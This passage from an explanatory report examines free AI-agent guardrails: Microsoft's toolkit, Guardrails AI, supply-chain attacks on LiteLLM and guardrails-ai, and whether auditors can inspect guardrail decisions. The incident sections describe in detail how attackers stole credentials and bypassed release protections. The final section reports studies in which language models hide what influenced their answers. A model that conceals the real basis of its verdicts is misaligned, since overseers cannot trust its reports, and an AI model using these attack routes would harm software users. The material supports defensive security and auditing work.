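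Microsoft said it opened the code mainly because agent governance is "too important to be controlled by any single vendor", and it hopes to move the project to a foundation. It also has a commercial interest. *Microsoft Releases Open Source Toolkit for AI Agent Runtime Security* (Gooding, 2026) points out that Microsoft sells several of the agent products the toolkit is meant to govern. A free guardrail could make customers more willing to buy those products.

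Microsoft claims that the toolkit addresses all ten of the main risks to agents identified by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. This means that Microsoft has matched each risk with a feature, not that it has shown how many attacks those features stop. For attacks that change an agent's goal, the feature is a classifier that judges the agent's intent. Gooding found in April that Microsoft had published no independent test of it. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit does not detect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning through outside content. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* claims full coverage of seven risks on a separate OWASP list about MCP and partial coverage of three.

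Microsoft reports that the toolkit evaluates its rules in under 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. That is the whole delay for a single agent in one process, but Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds for each message between agents on different machines, mostly because of identity checks and network travel. Even 50 milliseconds would be hard to notice, since a model often takes seconds to respond.

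Microsoft's list of the toolkit's limitations is more useful to a buyer than either figure. The toolkit checks each action separately, so an agent allowed to read a customer database and post to Slack can post the customer list in a public channel. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, it allows every action, and its dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". Developers can avoid this by turning on strict mode, which blocks any action that no rule allows. Agents written in Python and TypeScript have differently formatted identities, so a rule that matches one group by its prefix will miss the other.

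The packages have changed quickly. An early release on PyPI was labeled as for testing only and not signed by Microsoft, and a later one was a signed public preview. Rubinlake reports that version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five. According to PyPI, one package, *agent-governance-toolkit-core*, replaces five older ones. The old names still work but produce warnings, and developers don't need to change their import lines.

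The main installer was also once called `ai-agent-compliance`. PyPI's *Agent Governance* says the package is now `agent-governance-toolkit`, but gives an installation command with a third name, `agent-governance`. Small packages let a company install only what it needs, but give it more names and versions to track. Rubinlake advises companies to pin the exact version they use and to budget for changes even in minor releases.

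### The Guardrails Hub and its closure

Guardrails AI originally distributed its ready-made checks, which it calls validators, through its own registry, the Guardrails Hub. Developers needed an account key to install them. Some validators used machine-learning models, and developers could run those validators on the company's servers instead of downloading a model or renting hardware.

With version 0.11.0 of its framework, Guardrails AI moved the validators to PyPI as public packages that need no key. It announced that the old registry and the hosted models would close on 6 August 2026. Existing installation commands and imports kept working until then. Developers who relied on the hosted models had to run them on their own machines or set up their own server.

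The move made the validators easier to adopt for companies whose tools already download and scan packages from PyPI. It did not remove supply-chain risk, since attackers have published a malicious release of guardrails-ai itself. After the closure, users of the hosted models had to run and pay for a check that had been free. The permissive licence still allowed them to use the code but did not require the company to keep running its servers.

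### What downloads and stars count

Guardrails AI's framework has more than 250,000 downloads a month, according to its buyer, Harvey (2026). Per week, that is more than 500 times the 101 downloads *Agent Guardrail* had in one week. Socket's page *toolgovern-cli* lists 214 weekly downloads and two maintainers for another small guardrail.

Download counts show which tools developers have heard of, but they are a poor measure of how many agents those tools protect. Many companies automatically test their software after every change and reinstall all its packages each time. A team that makes 50 changes a day could produce 1,500 downloads a month without running a single agent. Another company might download a package once, store a copy internally and use it in thousands of agents. A package with 100 downloads a week may have almost no users, because services that copy or scan every new release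 also add to the count.

A download also doesn't show that the tool is guarding an agent. Developers can use Guardrails AI to check that a chatbot's answer contains a valid phone number, which involves no agent. A program can also include Microsoft's toolkit without loading any rules.

Microsoft's project has cited more than 9,400 clones (copies of the code) and 3,000 page views in two weeks as evidence of growth. There were about three times as many clones as views, which suggests that automated systems made many of the copies. NuGet, the registry for .NET code, listed 8,191 total downloads of the project's .NET package when version 4.0.0 was the latest.

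GitHub stars are even weaker evidence, because anyone with an account can give one without installing anything. Rubinlake counted about 6,180 stars for Microsoft's toolkit but could not name a company that used it in production. Some companies may well use it without disclosing it. Researchers would need companies' internal records of how many tool calls each guardrail checks to count protected agents, and few companies publish these.

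### Safeguards in public agent projects

Public code shows more directly what developers do, though only for projects that share it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects that each had at least 100 stars in May. Reviewers read the code, settings, documents and tests, and recorded how each agent could act and which safeguards its developers had included.

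Of the 148 projects in which an agent could run commands on the host computer, 137 (92.6%) had some form of approval or authorisation, and 103 (69.6%) had a sandbox or similar isolation. Coverage was uneven, however, because most agents have several ways to do the same thing. In 123 projects, the reviewers saw a possible way for an action that is checked in one mode to run without that check in another, such as an automatic mode. They flagged these paths for investigation but did not confirm them as flaws.

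Although 137 projects (87.3%) had ordinary software tests, only 8 (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. The developers of most projects therefore have little evidence that their safeguards would withstand a deliberate attack.

The study counts safeguards in the code but doesn't measure whether they work. It also doesn't separate ready-made guardrails from those that a project's developers wrote themselves. Its examples are mostly developer-written, such as the approval system in OpenAI's Codex. Free guardrails may often compete mainly with checks that an agent's own developers have already written.

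Madatha's study found 6,145 text files with project instructions for coding agents across 10,008 public GitHub repositories. Fewer than 1% of these files set limits on what the agent may do, while 33% of the files that control GitHub's automated workflows set limits. The result for agents is uncertain because the program that searched for limits was unreliable and found only 31 genuine cases. Developers may also set limits elsewhere, such as through hooks.

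The study provides stronger evidence that developers copy these files. About 10.1% were exact duplicates of a file in an unrelated repository, and in three quarters of the matching pairs, the two files had different owners. Most of the files (58%) had never changed after their author first saved them. Guardrail rules could spread in the same way, since they are often short text files too. Many projects would then get a good set of rules without a package or registry, but they would not receive later corrections.

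### Many projects named AgentGuard

The AgentGuard that Luo and colleagues built at Fudan University shares its name with at least eight unrelated projects and products, including the .NET library and the GoPlus program. Another, listed on the Go package site pkg.go.dev, pauses risky actions and asks for approval through Slack. Others include a web service that sits between an application and its model, and a tool for coding agents whose page, *Run AI Agents Without Fear*, advertises 26 built-in checks. The PyPI page *Helmet.js for AI Agents* describes a package that developers install as `pyagentguard`. The security company Akto sells a commercial AgentGuard.

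The eighth, from the GitHub account "hidearmoon", can conflict with Inter-Agent Guard because its sample code and Inter-Agent Guard's code both import a module called `agentguard`. A Python program can load only one module under that name, so if a developer installs both, the program may fail or run the wrong guardrail.

The shared name causes trouble even when nobody installs two of the tools. A company's security team may approve one AgentGuard and a developer may then install another. The tools also behave differently. The one for coding agents blocks any action it doesn't recognise, so a user who expects the same from every AgentGuard could leave an agent unprotected. If a warning reported a flaw in "AgentGuard", users of all nine tools would have to check whether it applied to them.

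Much of the work also overlaps. The .NET library and the web service each have their own patterns for prompt injection, personal data and leaked passwords. Their developers have to update these separately as attackers change their methods, and improvements to one aren't shared with the other.

Smaller projects can serve users whom the larger ones neglect. Strathweb's *Introducing AgentGuard* (2026) explains that Python developers already had NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, while .NET developers mostly had to write their own checks. Permissive licences also let small projects build on one another. AgentGuard, the .NET library, installs with a small prompt-injection detection model from the company StackOne rather than one of its own.

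Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* proposes a shared file format that could reduce the duplication. The file sets out when to check an agent's actions and how to enforce the result, whatever framework the agent uses. If other projects adopted the format, a company could change guardrails without rewriting its rules from scratch. However, the format is part of Microsoft's own toolkit, and competitors may prefer their own formats.

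Many small experiments make sense while nobody knows which design works best. They take little effort to start, especially now that coding agents can write much of the code. The burden falls mainly on users, who have to work out which project they are looking at and whether anyone will maintain it.

### Free tools and checks built into cloud platforms

For many companies, the alternative to a free guardrail is one their cloud provider already offers. Most of the guardrails in the Agent Security Index are commercial or cloud services. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails filters harmful content, personal data and prompt attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields checks users' messages and documents for attacks, and a preview feature scans the results of some tools.

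A cloud check avoids much of the adoption process described above. The company already has a contract with the provider, its lawyers have reviewed the terms, and its developers may only have to change a setting. The provider also maintains the detection models. But the company usually pays to use the service, cannot inspect how the service makes decisions, and has to send it text from any agents that run outside the provider's cloud.

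Free tools suit companies that run agents across several clouds or on their own machines. The core of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit works without Azure or any network connection. But free and paid products increasingly work together. In the toolkit's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Microsoft describes the free toolkit as the part that enforces rules and its paid Foundry Control Plane as the dashboard for managing all of a company's agents. In November, Microsoft promoted new governance features in Foundry to companies with agents spread across many teams.

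A company whose agents all run on one cloud will probably find the built-in check easier to adopt, even if a free one is just as good. It may still need a small rule-based guardrail for limits specific to its business, because a general service that looks for attacks and harmful text would not normally flag a polite request for a 900-dollar refund.

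## Dependencies and attacks through the software supply chain

A company that installs a free guardrail runs code from the guardrail's publisher and from the publisher of every package the guardrail needs. An attacker who compromises any of these publishers can reach the company, so a guardrail that needs fewer packages gives attackers fewer ways in. In 2026, attackers published malicious releases of two widely used AI packages, one of them a guardrail. Cutting dependencies would have prevented only part of the harm.

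### What an installation runs

When the shop's programmer types `pip install` and the name of a guardrail, Python's standard installer, pip, looks the package up on PyPI and normally picks the newest version that works with her copy of Python. It then reads that version's list of dependencies. Each entry usually gives a range, such as "2.0 or later", and pip picks the newest version in the range, then does the same for that package's own dependencies until nothing is missing. If two packages need incompatible versions of a third, pip tries older releases until it finds a compatible set. The same command can therefore install different code from one day to the next, even if the programmer has changed nothing.

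The new code can run at several points. If a package comes as source code, pip may run the publisher's build script during installation. Most packages come ready-built, so pip only unpacks them, and their code runs when a program imports (loads) them. Python also reads every `.pth` file in its package folder each time it starts, and these files can contain commands. A malicious package can use a `.pth` file to run code whenever someone starts Python on that machine, even for a program that never uses the package.

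A dependency's code has the same rights as the user who started it. Python puts no barrier between packages, so a small library that formats dates can read the same files and passwords as the guardrail that depends on it. It can also change the guardrail in memory, for example by replacing the function that checks refunds with one that approves them all.

### Why attackers want guardrails

Guardrails often run alongside valuable credentials. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to more than 100 AI models and can apply guardrails to them, may hold a company's keys for every model provider it uses. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* makes the same point about security scanners, which need broad access to the systems they examine. An attacker who controls such a tool can read the secrets there without breaking into anything else.

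Ordinary bugs can expose the same secrets. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that its gateway could log API keys in plain text when a custom guardrail returned the whole request. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM's feature for writing guardrails as code, which let anyone with a login run commands with full control of the server. Logging in was sometimes easy, because nearly one in ten of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations open to the internet accepted a default master key or needed no key.

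### Two dependency lists

The core of *obex* needs no other packages. LLM Guard, which uses trained models for many of its checks, lists about a dozen dependencies in its package file. These include PyTorch and Transformers, which run the models, and Presidio, Microsoft's library for finding personal data, and they have dependencies of their own. Transformers needs one package to download models and another to split text into tokens, and on Linux PyTorch usually installs a set of NVIDIA packages for graphics processors. A full installation of LLM Guard includes several dozen packages.

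Most of the dependencies on that list support features that *obex* lacks. Pattern matching can find a card number, but it can't reliably detect insults or people's names. A team that needs those checks must either depend on some machine-learning packages or send its text to an outside service.

A dependency list can also be long because a publisher splits its work into many packages. Guardrails AI publishes each of its ready-made checks on PyPI as a separate package, including one that tests whether text ends with a given string. A developer who wants ten of these checks adds ten packages but trusts only one more organisation.

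### A simple risk model

Suppose a guardrail has n dependencies, and each has a chance p of a malicious release in a given year. Let q be the chance that attackers publish a malicious release of the guardrail itself, for example with a stolen password. If these events are independent, the chance that every package stays clean all year is (1 − q)(1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one malicious release is therefore:

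1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

The figures in the table are illustrative, not measurements. They set p at 0.001, or one chance in a thousand.

| Dependencies | q = 0 | q = 1% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| 60 | 5.8% | 6.8% | 10.5% |

Cutting a project's dependencies from 60 to 2 removes nearly all the supply-chain risk if its own release process is perfectly safe, but only about half if that process has a 5% chance of failure. In the second case, removing the last two dependencies barely helps, because the total risk never falls below that of the release process itself.

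Using a single value of p for every dependency is crude, because attackers have more reason to target popular packages. They published malicious versions of LiteLLM in two attacks in 2026. A guardrail with LiteLLM as its only dependency could easily have been at more risk that year than one with 60 obscure dependencies.

The independence assumption also fails, because attackers work in campaigns. OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, attributes the malicious release to TeamPCP, the group that Trend Micro blames for the March attack on LiteLLM. The entry describes a worm, a self-spreading program, that steals passwords and then infects every package it can publish with them.

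If p stays the same for each package, links of this kind tend to make malicious releases come together, so a year with at least one is less likely than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, one account publishes all 60 packages and whoever steals it poisons them all, so the chance is 0.1% instead of 5.8%. With q at zero, the true figure can't exceed 6%, the sum of the 60 separate chances, however the attacks are linked. But the bad years are worse, since many packages turn malicious at once. A worm also raises p, by an amount nobody can predict.

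The formula counts malicious releases, not infected users. If a malicious version stays online for two and a half hours, an application that reinstalls its packages once a week, at a random time, has about a 1.5% chance of installing it. A system that reinstalls everything every half hour is certain to install it unless something blocks new versions.

### The attack on LiteLLM in March

The March attack began with Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM's developers used to check their builds for known flaws. In late February an attacker stole one of Trivy's access tokens, a kind of password for programs, through a badly configured automatic workflow. Aqua replaced its credentials, but later acknowledged that the attackers may have obtained some of the new ones too. According to Trend Micro, TeamPCP used still-valid credentials on 19 March to redirect 76 of the 77 version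 labels on Trivy's GitHub component to malicious code. This code ran before the real scan, which still gave its normal output, so users saw nothing wrong.

LiteLLM's build script always installed the newest version of the Trivy scanner from Aqua's package repository. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* traces the compromise to this step, which fetched a malicious Trivy release without checking its version or contents. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identified two further mistakes at LiteLLM, the company they run. Every build step shared one environment, and that environment held permanent passwords for publishing to PyPI and other registries, so the scanner could read the passwords used to release LiteLLM.

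On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, without changing the source code on GitHub. Its malicious code ran when someone started the LiteLLM gateway. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8, which added a `.pth` file so that the code ran each time Python started. The malicious code collected cloud passwords, database passwords and the keys for AI models, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

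Accounts differ on how long this lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry that held the files, so its figure is probably more accurate. PyPI also compared those downloads with LiteLLM's usual traffic of about 1,700 installations a minute, and estimated that 40 to 50% of installations automatically took the newest version.

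Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, discovered the attack largely by luck while testing a plugin for the coding tool Cursor. He hadn't chosen to install LiteLLM, which the plugin brought in as a transitive dependency. He noticed the problem because a bug in the attackers' code made it keep starting copies of itself until machines ran out of memory. Trend Micro thinks the theft could otherwise have continued for days or weeks.

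Fewer runtime dependencies would not have protected LiteLLM itself, because Trivy was a tool in its build process, not one of the packages that users install. A guardrail with no dependencies could be compromised the same way if its build process ran an unchecked scanner with access to the publishing password. In the risk model, this attack counts toward q.

A shorter list of dependencies would have helped downstream projects a great deal, because a project that did not depend on LiteLLM, directly or through another package, had no exposure to the malicious versions. According to the LiteLLM advisory, agent frameworks and MCP servers could have installed the package without their users' knowledge. Several projects that depended on it, including the agent framework CrewAI, prepared changes the same day to avoid the malicious versions.

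### The malicious guardrails-ai release

Seven weeks later, at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May, an attacker published a malicious version (0.10.1) of guardrails-ai, Guardrails AI's guardrail framework. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, according to OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), and PyPI then quarantined the project.

The attacker had stolen a GitHub access token from a Guardrails AI employee. According to Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, a security vendor's analysis that draws on Guardrails AI's advisory, the attacker used the token to start automatic workflows across the company's code repositories. These workflows exposed the secrets used to publish releases, and the attacker then published a version that differed from the clean one by about 15 lines in a single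 file. When a Linux program imported the guardrail, the extra lines downloaded and started a second program from an outside address.

That method let the attacker change the second program without publishing another release on PyPI. According to the advisory, Guardrails AI saw no requests to its own servers from version 0.10.1 and no evidence that anyone had taken user data through its systems. But the malicious code contacted the attacker's server, so Guardrails AI couldn't tell from its own records whether passwords had been stolen from customers' machines. The advisory therefore told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as compromised and replace every password it could reach.

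The attack also disrupted users who had avoided the bad version. PyPI quarantined the whole project, so during the quarantine people had to install the clean version 0.10.0 from GitHub. Two days after the attack, Guardrails AI cancelled all keys for its Hub. NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, later listed 0.10.2 as a safe upgrade.

Removing dependencies from guardrails-ai would not have stopped someone with a stolen employee token. It might have helped indirectly if the thief got the token through an infected package on the employee's computer, since any package a developer installs could expose the developer's passwords. But the editors, scanners and test programs on the computer matter as much for this risk as the guardrail's own dependencies.

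Projects that used guardrails-ai would again have benefited directly from having one dependency fewer. In the same wave of attacks, on 11 May, attackers also published a malicious version of Mistral's official Python package. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models, but it sends ordinary web requests to Mistral's service and never loads the official package, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that attack. Its developers had written a little more code themselves, and none of their users had to replace a password because of the malicious package.

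### Code run by the Guardrails Hub installer

Guardrails AI's installation tool also had a security flaw. Before the Hub closed in August, developers added checks by running `guardrails hub install`. The tool fetched a manifest, a short file describing the package, and ran the script named in its `post_install` field. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) records that versions up to 0.6.7 did this without validating the script's path. Anyone able to publish a malicious package on the Hub could therefore run code on the machine of a developer who installed it.

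OSV's *Guardrails AI contains a code injection vulnerability in its Hub package installation* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. The practical danger depended on who could publish to the Hub, which such scores don't capture well. Ordinary packages can also run code during installation, but companies have tools and practices for controlling pip, and a guardrail maker's private installer bypasses many of them. Moving the checks to PyPI removed this extra installation path.

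### The cost of writing or copying code

A developer who writes a Python guardrail without dependencies can still use Python's standard library, which reads JSON, XML and ZIP files and gets security fixes from Python's own developers. The library has no general-purpose encryption and no reader for YAML, a common format for settings. The developer has to write the code for these, copy it from another project or do without them.

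A rewritten parser, the code that turns text or a file into data, may interpret the same input differently from other parsers. The installer uv, a faster alternative to pip, has its own code for unpacking ZIP archives, the format of ready-built Python packages. PyPI reported that uv extracted some archives differently from installers that use Python's standard library. An attacker could have built a package that looked harmless to a scanner but unpacked into something else. PyPI found no evidence that anyone had done so on its service, and now rejects such archives.

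A similar problem can arise when a guardrail checks tool calls. Suppose an agent's refund request gives the amount twice, first as 90 dollars and then as 900. If the guardrail's home-made parser keeps the first figure and the payment tool keeps the last, the guardrail approves 90 dollars and the shop pays 900. The guardrail's developer can avoid this by using the same parser as the payment tool.

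New file formats create more places for security flaws. Guardrails AI invented an XML-based format called RAIL to describe what a model's output should look like. In July 2024, OSV's *Guardrails AI vulnerable to Improper Restriction of XML External Entity Reference* (2024) recorded a flaw of a type that can let one file pull in the contents of others on the same machine. A worse flaw was reported two months later. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024), the framework passed Python code inside an XML file to `eval`, a function that executes text as a program, so a user who loaded a malicious file would run whatever code an attacker had put in it.

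Even a small helper function can cause an outage. LiteLLM's developers had written a function that copies data while hiding passwords. In August 2026 they began using it on records of failed requests, each of which referred back to the list containing it. The function copied that list too, so the record roughly doubled in size with every retry, and in September a customer's servers repeatedly ran out of memory. Python's standard copying function keeps track of such references, but it doesn't hide passwords.

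The same incident shows how a fix can fail to reach a copy of the code. The developers corrected the fault in their main version on 3 September, but not in version 1.100.0, which they declared stable on 5 September. The customer's outage began on 7 September. Both versions belonged to the same company. An author who copied a function from a stranger's project two years earlier is less likely to hear about a correction.

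Larger projects have the same difficulty with bundled code. In September 2023 Google fixed a serious flaw in libwebp, a library for reading images, which attackers were already exploiting. Pillow, a popular Python package for images, includes its own copy of libwebp, so its users had to wait for a new Pillow release. Security scanners often miss copies like this because many compare the names and versions of installed packages with public advisories. If a guardrail's author pastes in 50 lines from another project, these scanners have no package name to check.

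No one knows how often small guardrails contain outdated copies. The closest evidence is Madatha's finding that most instruction files for coding agents had never changed, though many of those files may not have needed correction. The danger also depends on the kind of code. A rule that compares an amount with 100 needs no outside library and will rarely need a fix, but an author whose guardrail uses encryption or reads complicated files from strangers is better off depending on a well-maintained library.

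### Locked versions and waiting periods

Users can protect themselves without removing any packages by using a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package an application needs, including the transitive ones. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. The installer ignores newer versions and rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` gives weaker protection because it records versions but no hashes. In March, customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made bundle of the program and its packages) were unaffected because its developers had specified exact package versions.

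Build tools need the same treatment. Many projects referred to Trivy's GitHub component by a version label, which whoever controls the Trivy project can move to different code. Using a commit hash prevents this, because a hash always identifies the same exact state of the code.

Locking requires upkeep because someone has to notice when a locked package needs a security fix, update the lock file and test the result. A team that creates its lock file during an attack also locks in the malicious version, with a matching hash. The publisher of a guardrail library can't do much locking for its users, since strict version requirements would clash with those of other packages in the same application.

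A "dependency cooldown" is a waiting period during which the installer ignores a new release. PyPI gives three days as an example, which uv users can set with one line in their settings. PyPI quarantined the March versions in under three hours, and researchers found the May one in about two, so a three-day wait would have kept its users from installing either. It might not stop a better-made attack, since the March discovery depended on a bug the attackers had made. If everyone waited three days, fewer people would run into such bugs early, although researchers would still have time to scan new releases.

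Waiting also delays security fixes. PyPI advises users to combine waiting with a scanner for known flaws, and two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt security fixes from the wait by default. The delay has become more dangerous as attackers use AI agents to study patches. LiteLLM (2026) warned in October that a public fix can give attackers "an immediate blueprint" for targeting people who haven't upgraded. It announced a private registry that will supply fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release. Users outside the registry will get those fixes later, which is in tension with the idea that everyone gets the same free tool.

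### Publishing credentials and signed releases

Publishers can make stolen credentials less useful. A traditional PyPI token works until somebody cancels it, so a thief may still be able to use it months later. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (September 2025) describes attackers who altered automated workflows in many projects to send such tokens to their own servers. The attackers obtained some tokens but apparently never used them on PyPI, which cancelled the affected tokens.

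Trusted Publishing, PyPI's alternative, lets a project publish without storing a permanent token. PyPI recognises a particular workflow in a particular code repository and gives it a token that soon expires. The workflow must run on one of four supported platforms, such as GitHub or GitLab, so the project depends more on the security of its account there. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after March. The company also paused all releases for a week while it rebuilt its publishing process and had outside specialists examine its code, as LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes.

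This approach goes with signed provenance, a digitally signed record of which repository and workflow produced a file. The malicious LiteLLM versions in March bypassed the project's normal build, so they would have lacked a valid record if the project had been publishing them. This protects users only if they or their installer check the record and reject files without a valid one.

LiteLLM's new defences failed in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when staff accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running agents. They soon removed the file and marked its keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the tool and took a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. With that token the attacker could change all of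 the company's code and collect two engineers' tokens.

The attacker first tried to redirect the release system to a malicious repository through the normal approval process. When that failed, the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the protection. A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the team had relaxed this rule the same week to publish fixes faster. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. LiteLLM's own system then built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0, so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid.

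The LiteLLM release went out on 21 October and stayed on PyPI for just under two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz estimated 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models the logins could reach. In November LiteLLM stopped using a stored key to sign its releases. This removes the risk of a stolen signing key but would not stop someone who controls the release system.

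The table compares how the defences would probably have worked in each attack. The judgements about credentials and provenance are the least certain, because they depend on each project's setup.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | guardrails-ai, May | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer runtime dependencies in the attacked project | No help | No help | No help |
| A downstream project that doesn't use the package | Safe | Safe | Safe |
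| A lock file with hashes, made before the attack | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A three-day wait | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Probably harder to attack | Unclear, since the attacker could start workflows | No help |
| Users who check provenance | Probably safe, if the project had published it | Probably safe, if the project had published it | No help |

Small guardrails are also easier to check when users upgrade. Anyone who compared guardrails-ai 0.10.0 with 0.10.1 would have found about 15 new lines that downloaded and ran a program. One person can make that comparison before every upgrade of a package as small as *obex*, and there is only one package to compare. The October LiteLLM release hid its malware in compiled code, which people can't read as they would Python, but a compiled file would look suspicious in a package that had only ever contained a few short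 Python files.

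## Whether users can inspect how a guardrail decides

Anyone who can read all of a small guardrail's code can check a new release for tampering and see how the program decides. But an auditor might have other questions about the shop's refund agent that reading the code doesn't answer.

### Four questions for an auditor

Auditors may want to read the steps that lead from a tool call to a decision, and to reproduce a decision by running the same call again. They may also want to know which of the agent's actions reach the guardrail and how often its decisions are right. A guardrail can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, a rule file that anyone can read may apply to only half of an agent's actions, and a guard model may be right 99 times in 100 although nobody can explain why.

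| | Read the logic | Reproduce a decision | Know which actions it checks | Know how often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes for rules, no for a model | Yes for rules, given the same input and state | Partly, because each company connects it differently | No |
| Open weights | No | Nearly, given the same input and settings | No | No, but anyone can run tests |
| Decision logs | Only the recorded reason | They supply the input | Only actions that reached the guardrail | Only if people review the decisions |
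| Tests | No | They show whether repeated runs agree | Yes, if testers have a separate record of what the agent did | Yes, for cases like those in the test |

Publishing a guardrail's rules can help attackers as well as auditors. But keeping them secret shuts out researchers who might find the gaps before attackers do. Pakzad (2026) notes in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that open guardrails make independent evaluation possible.

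### The refund under written rules

Suppose the shop's programmer writes the following check in Python. The `order` record comes from the shop's own database, so the agent cannot change it.

```python
def check(tool, args, order):
    if tool == "refund_payment":
        if args["amount"] > order["price_paid"]:
            return "block", "more than the customer paid"
        if args["amount"] > 100:
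            return "ask", "refund above 100 dollars"
        return "allow", "refund of 100 dollars or less"
    return "block", "no rule for this tool"
```

The agent calls `refund_payment` with an amount of 900 for a camera that cost 900 dollars. The tool's name matches, so Python compares the amount with the price. They are equal, so the rule for refunds above the price does not apply. The amount is more than 100, so the function returns "ask" with its reason, and a member of staff decides.

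The order of the rules matters. If the agent requests 1,200 dollars for the same camera, the price rule blocks the call. If the programmer had put the 100-dollar rule first, the same request would have gone to a staff member, who might have approved it. Some rule engines avoid this problem. Cedar, an open-source policy language, allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it, whatever order the rules are in.

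The last line is the default. No rule mentions `issue_store_credit`, so the function blocks any call to that tool. If the last line returned "allow" instead, as *Agent Guardrail* does by default, the call would go through.

To reproduce the decision, an auditor needs this file, the tool call, and the order record as it was at the time, because a later price correction could change the result.

The function also stops at the first rule that applies, so a customer whose request breaks several rules gets only one reason. Companies increasingly have a language model explain such decisions to people, and the model can leave out reasons too. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, scored 141,750 explanations that 20 models wrote for refusals under seven sets of exact rules, including US benefit rules. In one case, an applicant for public housing had too many assets and also owned a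 home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. The model's explanation was true but mentioned only the assets, so an applicant who acted on it would be refused again.

In six of the seven rule sets, when a refusal had several independent reasons, fixing only one almost never changed the outcome. The best commercial models named enough of the reasons in 92 to 99% of refusals with several reasons, while the weakest open model did so in 23%. The shop could reduce the problem by having its function collect every rule a request breaks and passing on the whole list.

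### The refund under a guard model

A guard model replaces the written rules with a score. Suppose the shop has trained a small classifier on past refund requests. For the camera refund, it produces the number 1.3 for "improper" and 0.8 for "proper" (both invented for this example). A standard formula turns the difference between them into a score between 0 and 1:

1 / (1 + e^−(1.3 − 0.8)) = 0.62

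If a guard model scores a refund at 0.62, the shop will block it with a threshold of 0.5 but allow it with a threshold of 0.7. An auditor can read the threshold and ask why the shop chose it, but can't see how the model produced the score. *ConsisGuard* (2026) notes that guard models that only assign labels give limited evidence of how they reached a decision.

Open weights let an auditor rerun the request with the amount changed to 90 dollars. If the score falls to 0.2, the amount mattered in this case. She cannot infer a general rule from this, because the model may treat the same amount differently when a request is worded differently. She can read the score of 0.62 as a 62% chance that the refund is improper only if the shop has checked past scores against which refunds turned out to be improper.

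Her score may differ slightly from the shop's because graphics processors can round numbers differently. The difference matters only for requests that score close to the threshold. With a hosted model, she may not be able to repeat the decision at all, because the provider may have since replaced the model.

### The refund under a written policy and a model

A model that reads a policy seems to combine the advantages of both methods. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) lists the models' full chain of thought, the reasoning they write before a verdict, among their features. In the camera example, the model might write that the amount is 900 dollars, that the shop's policy therefore requires the warehouse to confirm the return, and that the conversation contains no confirmation. It would then give the verdict "violation".

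When a guardrail model writes out the reasons for its verdict, an auditor can check each step against the policy and the conversation, and may find that the model misread one of them. But the written reasons may not show what caused the verdict, which can depend on anything in the model's input, including the customer's name, the tone of the message and the order of the sentences in the policy. For example, the model might refuse a refund partly because the customer was rude, yet give a correct argument from the policy that doesn't mention the rudeness.

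Language models do not always disclose what influenced their answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models used hidden cues to reach an answer but left those cues out of their reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers inserted hints into models' reasoning that led them to leave an expected item out of a list, then asked why the item was missing. The models tended not to admit that the hints had influenced them. It is less clear whether guardrails do the same, because few developers have checked. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that the reasoning produced by reasoning guardrails is often presented as an explanation, generally without analysis of whether it reflects the real basis of the decision.

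The shop can run a partial check itself by rewriting the customer's message politely, keeping every fact the same, and submitting it again. If the verdict changes, the guardrail's written reasons left out something that affected the verdict.

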